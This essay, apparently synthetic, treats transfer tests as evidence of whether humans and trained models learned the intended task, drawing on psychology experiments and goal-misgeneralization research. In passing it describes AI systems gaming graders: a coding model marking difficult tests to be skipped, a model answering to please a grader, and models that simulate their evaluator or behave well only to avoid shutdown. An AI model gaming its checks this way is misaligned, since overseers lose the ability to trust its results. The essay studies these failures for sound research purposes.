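# Transfer tests as evidence that a trained model learned the intended task

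## Why a high training score does not show what was learned

In a transfer test, researchers give a learner cases that differ from the training cases in some chosen way, and use the results to infer what it learned in training. Psychologists have run such tests on people since Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's experiments of 1901, and AI researchers now run them on trained models. Both need these tests because learners can get the same score on the training material even when they have learned quite different things.

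The usual illustration is an experiment that the psychologist Charles Judd described in 1908. Fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims where the target appears to be will miss. One group heard a full explanation of refraction before they started, while the other just practised. At twelve inches the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle the dart and theory didn't help with that. When the experimenters cut the depth to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

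Anyone who had seen only the twelve-inch results would have concluded that the lesson on refraction had not helped. Bransford and Schwartz write in *Rethinking Transfer* that kinds of learning that look equivalent on a memory test can look very different on a transfer test, and they cite Judd's work as a classic. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) calls it one of the most famous early studies of learning with understanding.

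Judd's classic experiment is shaky evidence because he did not report how many boys took part, exactly what the experimenters told them, or any scores. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran an approximate replication. They soon replaced the darts with an air gun because the darts bounced off the water and flew badly (boys missed a seven-inch target at eight feet with 1,520 of 3,400 throws). Ninety eighth-grade boys, in three groups of thirty, shot at a target under six inches of water until they hit it three times in a row, then did the same at two inches. One group got no explanation, another read a short account of refraction, and the third read the same account plus one sentence pointing out that deeper water shifts the image further.

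| Group | Average shots to mastery, six inches | Average shots to mastery, two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Refraction explained | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Refraction explained, plus the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Theory helped, as Judd had found, but it helped from the start. The boys with the fullest explanation led the boys with none by 1.37 shots at the first depth and by 1.40 at the second, so changing the depth barely widened the gap. All three groups improved by about three shots. Most of the differences were small enough to be chance, and only the 1.40 was fairly reliable. The results may differ from Judd's because an air gun takes little skill at this range, so the boys only had to work out where to aim, and knowing about refraction helps with that at any depth.

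The finding people cite Judd for, that the groups did equally well in practice and very differently afterwards, therefore rests on an account that gives no numbers. The design is still good, because testing at a new depth can distinguish boys who learned different things. A boy who has learned "aim this far below the target" and a boy who has learned how water bends light will throw alike when the target is under twelve inches of water and differently when it is under four.

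### How a score shapes a model

Reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training language models, creates the same problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) names its three components: a base model that can already produce text, a set of prompts, and a reward function that turns each output into a number. In a common version, the model answers each prompt several times. The training program scores the answers, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats this with new prompts. If the model can reach the right answer by calculating or by copying, and the reward function checks only the answer, the update strengthens whichever method the model used.

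Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into a formula. Take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with the user. Let *s* be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for answers without it, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. The change in how common the trait is, ΔT, is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

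the covariance between the two. Biologists know the full version, which has a second term for traits that themselves change between steps, as the Price equation. It means that a trait spreads whenever the answers that carry it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely. The reward need not have anything to do with the trait. The trait does have to be there already, though: if no answer shows it, there is nothing to strengthen.

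Soubki and colleagues tested for this in a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. After training, the researchers gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the wrong hint changed the answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

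Training can teach a model to follow a hint that is right only half the time. Suppose a model picks blindly among four options and is given such a hint. Its pick is correct 50 percent of the time when it matches the hint and about 17 percent of the time when it doesn't. Picks that match the hint are therefore rewarded at a higher rate, so the model learns to agree with the hint more often. If the hint were right 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing, the model would gain nothing from agreeing with it.

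In the run with 90 percent accurate hints, a model that always copies the hint scores 90 percent in training, and so does a model that ignores the hint and gets nine sums in ten right. A training score of 90 percent therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to do the sums or to copy the hint.

A score can also rise partly because a model learns to format its answers correctly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared strict and lenient marking of mathematics answers after short training runs. Strict accuracy rose a lot, along with the share of answers inside the required tags, while lenient accuracy rose only modestly. Much of what the models had learned was to put the answer where the marking program could find it.

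### Terms

Two examples are enough to illustrate all the terms. One is the model with the hints. The other is an algebra student who chooses the method for each exercise by looking at which chapter it is in. The National Research Council describes students with this habit, who wrongly believe they know when to use a method.

The *intended task* is what the designers wanted the learner to learn, as opposed to what the score measured. The teacher wants the student to recognize which method a problem requires, and the model's designers want the model to do the arithmetic.

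A *proxy* is anything that correlates with success on the intended task during training but may not elsewhere. The student's proxy is the chapter, and the model's is the hint.

*Gaming* means earning the score through a proxy without doing the intended task. The student games the test by applying the current chapter's formula without asking what kind of problem it is, and the model does so by returning the suggested letter. Unlike in ordinary speech, the word does not imply intent here. The student may sincerely believe that this is algebra, and the model need not represent what it is doing.

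The *grader* is whatever scores the output. The student's grader is a teacher with an answer key, and the model's is a program that compares its answer letter with the correct one. Other training runs use software tests, a human judge, or a reward model (a second model trained to do the scoring).

An exam that mixes problems from every chapter could be a *transfer test* for the student, and the set of questions with wrong hints was one for the model.

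*Near transfer* means applying what was learned to cases much like those in training, and *far transfer* means applying it to cases unlike them in content or setting. A student shows near transfer by solving the same type of equation on a shuffled worksheet, and far transfer by using it at home to compare two phone contracts. For the model, doing the same sums without any hint would be near transfer, and finding the wrong total in a company's invoices would be far transfer. There is no agreed line between the two. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which a new case can differ from the old ones.

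A tester can also think a case is close to the training task when it isn't. The National Research Council describes a college student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to over seventy. He knew many winning times from famous races and had been grouping the digits into times. When he was tested with letters, he could again recall only about seven.

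### Five things a high-scoring model may have learned

1. The intended task. The model does the sums, and a wrong hint makes no difference to its answer.

2. Remembered answers. The model has stored the solutions to its training problems, or a fixed recipe for them. The psychologist Max Wertheimer found the human version in pupils who had learned the area of a parallelogram by rote: they did well on ordinary parallelograms, and their response to unfamiliar figures was "We haven't had that yet."

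3. A surface shortcut. Some feature of the question goes along with the right answer, and the model uses that feature. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

4. A trick that fools one grader. Here the weakness is in the marking and not in the questions. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that marks difficult tests as ones to skip, which does nothing for the program and would not get past a person who read the code. Schools have their own version in test preparation that raises marks on one exam more than it raises knowledge of the subject.

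5. A general habit of working out what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their examples a model had to produce a random odd number, noticed stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

A model can learn a mixture of these. It might calculate when the numbers are small and copy the hint when they are large, and many such mixtures would earn the same score. Reward-seeking also differs from the rest because it does not have to involve gaming. If the model believes that the grader rewards honest work on the intended task, it may do that work well until its belief changes.

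### Able to do the task, or directed at it

Asking whether a model learned the task therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the model can do the task. The second is whether it is directed at the task, so that its behaviour still serves the task when following a proxy would lead to different behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a case where, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with a different one. Under this definition, a capability may take some further tuning to bring out, while a goal has to show in the model's behaviour without any tuning. The standard example is the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which could still get through new levels of a video game but no longer went for the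 coin.

The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that plans using one component to predict what will happen and another to score the outcomes. Better predictions should help if the system acts incompetently in new situations, but they could make things worse if the scoring component is biased, because the system would then plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

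One transfer test often answers only one of the questions. Suppose the arithmetic model follows a wrong hint. This is evidence about what directs its answers, but it does not show whether the model can add. The tester can check that by removing the hint. If the model then gets the sums right, it could do them all along. If it fails, it may never have learned to. Judd did not need to separate these questions because the boys were presumably all trying to hit the target, so a miss at a depth of four inches meant that a boy did not know where to aim.

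The two are sometimes hard to distinguish, even in principle. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this is difficult in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and may not visibly pursue anything. The pneumonia classifier is an example. When it fails on X-rays from a new hospital, the wrong diagnoses alone don't show whether it is unable to detect the disease or has features that would detect it but gives them too little weight.

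## Stating the rival explanations and finding cases that separate them

To find out which of these things a model learned, a tester should first write down how the model would behave on the new cases if it had learned each one. If the expected behaviour is the same for all of them, the test can't distinguish between them. For instance, testing the arithmetic model on a hundred new sums with correct hints would reveal almost nothing about whether it copies the hints.

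Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose the tester is comparing two explanations: the model learned the intended task, or it learned one particular proxy. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. A test result changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(result if intended task) ÷ P(result if proxy)

The last part, one probability divided by the other, is the *likelihood ratio*. A result equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

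In an invented example, a tester starts with even odds that a model learned the intended task rather than the proxy. The model passes an ordinary question with probability 0.9 if it learned the intended task and 0.85 if it learned the proxy. One pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Ten independent passes multiply them by about 1.8, which raises the probability that it learned the intended task from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

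Now the tester tries a *distinguishing case*, one in which the intended task and the proxy call for different behaviour. A model that learned the task passes with probability 0.8, and a model that learned the proxy passes with probability 0.05. A single pass multiplies the odds that the model learned the task by 16, raising the probability from 50 to 94 percent. It would take 49 passes on ordinary cases to raise it as much. The distinguishing case is a better test even though it is harder for a model that learned the task. That difficulty does make a failure weaker evidence. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, which cuts them to about a fifth.

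Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the results are independent, meaning that under either explanation the first result doesn't help to predict the second. Questions written from one template usually break this condition. Suppose the tester makes ten distinguishing questions by changing the numbers in one of them, and the model passes all ten. Multiplying ten ratios of 16 gives about a trillion to one. But the 0.05 may be the chance that a proxy-following model has a second trick that fits this template, in which case it will pass all ten. The 0.8 may likewise be the chance that a capable model understands the wording. After the first pass, both kinds of model would then pass the other nine almost every time, and the whole set would give a ratio of about 16, the same as one question. Ten questions that each break the proxy in a different way give much stronger evidence, though they take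 longer to write.

### Water jars

Psychologists can measure such probabilities when they create the habit themselves, because they know who has it. In the classic experiments, published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. He first drilled them on problems that could all be solved by one roundabout method: fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. Later problems showed whether they were still using it. The examples below use jar sizes from *Mind the Trap* (2012), a study of rigid thinking.

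| Kind of problem | A | B | C | Amount wanted | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Both methods work on a critical problem, so a correct answer doesn't show whether someone looked at the jars or applied the formula. The formula gives the wrong amount on the extinction problem. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes Luchins's usual sequence as six drill problems, two critical ones, the extinction problem and two more critical ones. In one group of college freshmen, 77 percent of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method.

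Luchins believed that the amount of drill made no difference after the first problem, but he never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil (2009) did so in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They randomly assigned students to solve between 0 and 40 drill problems and excluded 16 people who already knew of Luchins's puzzles, which left 81.

| Drill problems | Used the direct method on both of the first critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
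|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The students with the most practice did best on the drill. They got nearly everything right and took about 18 seconds on their last drill problem, against 32 seconds for students who had only one. Marks on the first two critical problems wouldn't have revealed the habit either, since 79 of the 81 students got both right. Crooks and McNeil could detect it only by looking at which method each student had used, or by giving them a problem where the habit fails.

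Of the students who had no drill, 95% solved the extinction problem, compared with 43% of those who had 40 drill problems. Solving it therefore favours "no drill" by a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 (95 to 43), and failing it favours "heavily drilled" by about 11 (57 to 5). Failure is the stronger evidence here because almost everyone without the habit solves the problem, whereas in the invented example success was stronger. The groups averaged fewer than fourteen people, so the figure of 11 is very rough.

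The results from the students with ten drill problems show the risk of relying on a single distinguishing case. None of them used the direct method on both of the first critical problems, so they had clearly formed the habit, yet all of them solved the extinction problem. They could do the subtraction, see that it gave the wrong amount, and look for another method. A learner who can notice that a proxy has failed may drop it for that one question and go back to it afterwards. The tester therefore also needs cases where the learner can't tell that the proxy has failed, or a record of the method the learner used.

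Shulman raised a different objection to the critical problems. Someone who has the formula ready can finish in a few seconds and might well lose time by looking for a shortcut, so using the long method could be sensible. He had run an experiment on rats that avoids this objection. Ten rats first learned a short, direct path to food, and Shulman then used a harness to make each of them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, they took the long path far more often than they had before the harness runs, even though it required more effort and the early runs had shown that they could take the short one.

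### The coin at the end of the level

The agent that no longer went for the coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first paper to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. An early version of the paper called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure".

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. But the researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. Getting the coin always meant getting to the end, and millions more levels of this kind would not have separated the two. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Agents did much better when just 2 percent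 of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

An agent that runs past the coin has not learned to get the coin. It may instead have learned to move right, or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. Moving the coin doesn't separate these two proxies, since both lead to the end of the level. So the researchers built an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, as an agent that had learned to move right would. But the component that estimates future reward during training gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different proxies.

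Sometimes the designers have not settled what the intended task is. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour. A tester has to get them to specify which they meant before the trial, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the agent did what they intended.

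*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a large language model. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer in each dialogue asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but these new cases could not show whether it had learned to "ask for the values you need" or to "always ask something before answering". The two rules lead to different behavior when an expression has no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was, which fits the second rule.

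### Measuring both kinds of return

After moving the coin, a tester would naturally count how often the agent gets it. This measures the agent's *true return*, the reward it collects for the intended task, but a middling score can be mistaken for a half-learned task because an agent can also get the coin just by moving right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a blind program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on the way. The small gap may well come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

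The tester should also measure the *proxy return*, the reward the agent would have collected if the designers had rewarded the proxy. In CoinRun, the tester would count how often the agent reaches the end of the level.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows why a low score alone can't distinguish learning the wrong goal from lacking ability. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the new bot around the obstacles, even though it could observe its reward becoming increasingly negative. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, but it was still very good at following its partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer navigate and got stuck in one place.

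| | High proxy return | Low proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| **High true return** | The case may not separate the two goals | Evidence that the model learned the intended task |
| **Low true return** | The model is capable and pursues the proxy | The model is incapable, or pursues something nobody measured |

The bottom right-hand cell is hard to interpret, since an agent pursuing a third goal would look incompetent on both measures. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with another likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the agent's path is if it was pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if it was following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid where any open square could be the goal, a path to the goal's old position was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A memorised path, from a policy that failed when the starting point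 moved, got 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it soon becomes unmanageable in environments much larger than a grid.

### How rare distinguishing cases can be

The CoinRun agents improved when a few training levels had misplaced coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal over a set of possible levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

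Their standard example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach some cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese usually makes the level distinguishing, but if walls seal the cheese off, every policy earns nothing and the level can't separate them. The words "at least one" also matter, because if two equally short routes lead to the corner and one passes over the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner may collect it by luck. A tester should check for both sealed-off cheese and routes like this before counting a level as evidence.

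Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β their share in deployment. Let ε be the optimisation tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average return training may stop. Returns run from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with two properties:

- its average training return is within ε of the best possible;
- in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly, and falls more than βC short of the best true return.

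The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up only α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. If α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, C is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the policy can finish training within 0.01 of the best score and then lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment.

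This shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on which solutions the network and the algorithm tend towards. The same arithmetic applies to the usual practice of testing on held-out cases from the same source as the training cases. If one held-out case in a hundred is distinguishing, following the proxy lowers a model's score by at most one percentage point, so a tester has to score the distinguishing cases separately.

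The second theorem is about a different training method, called minimax-regret training. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the policy learns to minimize that maximum regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so an ideal adversary will keep choosing such levels, however rare they were at first.

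Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return on any mix of levels from the same space. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret on any mix of levels is also at most ε.

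They then tried both kinds of training in small mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, needed quite a lot of distinguishing levels.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
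| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The keys maze copies an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Opening a chest earns the reward and uses up a key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce, as in most training levels. It wastes time when there are more keys than chests, but agents still do it. Below the shares in the table, agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return on the distinguishing ones, so they were capable but pursuing the wrong goal.

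Regret-based training usually still worked at lower shares of distinguishing levels. One method stores the highest-regret levels found so far and trains on them again. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they calculated by solving each maze.

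Outside a toy maze, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return. The practical version estimates it from the best return seen so far. On the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training, apparently because agents found good results so rarely when chests were scarce that the estimates were misleading.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems. Two percent was enough in CoinRun, and the dish maze was designed to favor the proxy by encoding the dish six times in the mouse's input and the cheese only once. More seriously, both the theorem and the experiments assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. A human judge or a reward model may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, and then training on more of them would strengthen the proxy. The grader's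 judgment can even be the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even when every training evaluation was correct.

### Finding proxies nobody has named

A tester can only write a distinguishing case for a proxy that somebody has thought of. Searching for high-regret cases avoids this limit, because the tester needs to know only the true goal. The tester can freeze a trained model and look for high-regret levels, where it scores far below the best possible score. This is better than looking for the lowest scores, which would turn up mazes where the cheese is out of reach and no model could do better, so the regret is zero.

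The search covers only the cases it can generate. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls but never took the cheese out of the corner, so it could not produce distinguishing levels if it started with none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when it started with no distinguishing levels. High regret also doesn't identify a proxy, since the mouse may just be bad at long mazes. The tester has to look at what the failures have in common, guess at a proxy, and check the guess on fresh cases, because the failures that suggested the proxy can't independently test it.

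A tester can also vary the features of a case systematically to see which ones matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young offered every agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, 100 times each. An agent's choices were orderly enough that scores fitted to some of them predicted which object it would favour in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

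Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas colour mattered more with the yellow gem, so it would be risky to assume either in a new system. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features no longer related to the reward. A tester who considers only the latest round of training could therefore miss a proxy left over from an earlier one. However, the method only measures preferences for features the tester varies. If an agent had also preferred objects on the left of the maze, Brown and Young's scores for colour and shape could not have represented that preference.

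Armstrong and colleagues used a program to generate the explanations. Given images from 50 levels with moved coins, but no rewards for those levels, it produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person can look at sample images and pick the right one, which is much easier than thinking of the proxy themselves. After that choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, up from 59.13. But the program needs images from the new setting, so it can't be used to anticipate a change nobody has encountered, and the person can choose only from the reward functions it produces. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

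*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping many models that all fit the training data and consulting a human whenever their outputs differ. Each input where they differ may separate the rival explanations, and nobody has to identify the proxy beforehand. Requiring all the models to agree may mean consulting the human far too often, though, and if they all learned the same proxy, their outputs will match and the human won't be consulted at all.

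Proxies are hardest to find when they depend on something that never changed during training. The same paper describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers" led to the same bookings then, and hardly anyone writing tests in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic, when the two goals would lead to different ones. A tester can list what stayed constant in training and vary those things one at a time. But the list has no natural end, and working through it may not expose a model that behaves well only because it expects to be shut down otherwise.

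## Deciding how far from training to test

Each time a tester varies something that stayed constant in training, the test moves further from training, and a model that learned the intended task may fail because of that distance alone. To decide how far to go, the tester needs to know how quickly performance normally falls as cases become less like those the model trained on.

### Judging areas

Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) reports the classic measurements. Six people guessed the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, all with nearly the same proportions, and looked up the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they guessed the first set again, which contained rectangles of the practised proportions, triangles, circles and irregular shapes.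 The table gives each person's average error after practice as a percentage of the error before it.

| Person | Practised shape | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 42 | 75 |

Everyone except Be. improved less on the other shapes than on the practised one, relative to where they had started, and two people's errors on the other shapes grew. Removing the feedback also reduced accuracy. Br.'s average error on rectangles of the test sizes was 3.7 square centimetres at the end of practice and 14.7 in the test, when there were no true areas to look up.

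In a second paper, Thorndike and Woodworth tested areas of other sizes. People generally improved less the further the new areas were from the practised range, except on the very largest areas. W. also practised on lines of up to an inch and a half, and reduced the total error to 22 percent of its first value. W.'s total error on lines of six to twelve inches then rose from 7.5 inches to 11.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably helps with a new task only where the two tasks share *identical elements*. One such element is a remembered standard, as when someone estimates a triangle's area by recalling a rectangle of known area that looks about as big. Another is a habit, such as the one the subject Be. had learned of correcting for a constant error, which helps with any shape. Because any two tasks have something in common, the theory is hard to refute unless the tester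 names the shared elements before seeing the scores.

Some of the improvement came from learning how big the units were, which is much simpler than acquiring a skill. One woman, N., knew how long a centimetre was but couldn't picture areas in square centimetres. Looking at four sample areas for two minutes cut her average error on four small shapes from 22.7 to 8.8. Another 28 rounds of practice only reduced it to 6.0.

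### The general and the doctor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether students would carry an idea from a war story to a medical problem. In the medical problem, a doctor must use rays to destroy a stomach tumour because surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In an earlier study by Karl Duncker, only 2 of 42 people found this solution, both with prompting.

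In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads would blow up a whole army but let small groups pass, so he divides his troops and sends them down all the roads at the same time. Twenty-seven students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, then tried the doctor's problem. Twelve of them also read that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of these (92 percent) solved the problem. Of the fifteen who did not read this, three (20 percent) solved it, but two of those three gave only part of the solution and had not considered using the stories.

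Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because the students without the hint had recalled an average of 33.5 of the story's 43 statements, and the students with it had recalled 32.1. In another experiment with only the one story, 43 percent found the solution before any hint and 76 percent had found it by the end, compared with 10 percent of a control group that read an irrelevant story. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

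Gick and Holyoak also varied the distance, this time telling all readers that the story might help. When the general in the story attacked a fortress, 76 percent of readers gave at least part of the solution. When he divided his troops to stage a parade that the whole country could see, 49 percent did, though the description of what he did was almost identical. Among students who read no story, 8 percent did.

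*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it, and applying it. Students without the hint mostly failed to recognise the connection. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use worked examples as guides, but people do this much less often when the example and the new problem come from different fields and look different.

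The distance between two problems also depends on who is judging it. The same review describes an experiment in which physics experts sorted problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices sorted by surface features. Two problems that seem similar to the person writing the test can therefore seem very different to the learner.

### Nine kinds of distance

The students who read about the general moved from warfare to medicine, but they stayed in the same session and worked on paper throughout. Calling this "far" transfer obscures how close the test was to the training in most other ways. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* separates nine dimensions of transfer, three for the content (what the learner carries over and how the tester measures it) and six for the context.

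Suppose developers used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix bugs in Python web applications. The agent worked alone in an isolated environment and was rewarded when the software tests passed.

| Dimension | What it covers | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A specific procedure or a general principle | Running the failing test first, or finding the cause before changing anything |
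| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Fewer steps, more bugs fixed, or a better search for the cause |
| Memory demands | How much the learner must recall and choose unaided | The prompt names the method, or the agent has to think of it |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Another web application, a physics simulation, or an error in a legal contract |
| Physical context | The place | The same environment, or a computer with different tools |
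| Temporal context | The time since learning | Straight after training, or after later training on something else |
| Functional context | The purpose | A scored exercise, or a fault that is costing a shop its orders |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Alone, or with a person who changes the request halfway |
| Modality | The form of the material | A written bug report, or a screenshot |

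The comparison with people is weakest for time. People forget, but a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so waiting a month before testing changes nothing. Further training can change the parameters, so the table uses that instead of elapsed time.

Barnett and Ceci argue that the century-long dispute over far transfer made little progress because researchers compared studies that had changed different things. For the same reason, they think estimating a single effect size for far transfer is a mistake. If the coding agent gains 20 points on physics simulations and nothing on contracts, the average gain of 10 describes neither result. Adding another contract test would lower the average even though the agent had not changed. An average is more useful when the studies changed similar things, and it is worth checking whether they did in meta-analyses of cognitive training too.

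### How much a far failure tells

In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that most studies fail to find transfer, and that the rest find it only by using generous criteria. Bransford and Schwartz quote his conclusion that nothing since had contradicted Thorndike's view that transfer is rare and depends on how similar two situations are.

Bransford and Schwartz reply that some reported failures came from people who had never learned the original material properly. They add that the usual test has people solve a problem without help, which hides how well their earlier learning has prepared them to learn something new. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but note that nobody had tested other important conditions.

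Part of the disagreement is over what should count as transfer. Detterman defined it as repeating a behaviour in a new situation, and most of the students who memorised the story didn't do that until they got a hint. But if a tester wants to know whether they had learned the general's method, the hint condition shows that they had.

Detterman's critics don't claim that people reliably succeed on tests far from their training, so failing such a test is weak evidence that someone didn't learn the original material. Suppose a tester uses the doctor's problem to check whether a student has memorised the story. Without a hint, 80 percent of the students who knew the story failed, as did 92 percent of the students in the other experiment who had never seen it. A failure therefore favours "never saw it" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. With a hint, just 8 percent of those who knew the story failed,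 which raises the ratio to about 11. The groups were small, but the ratios differ greatly.

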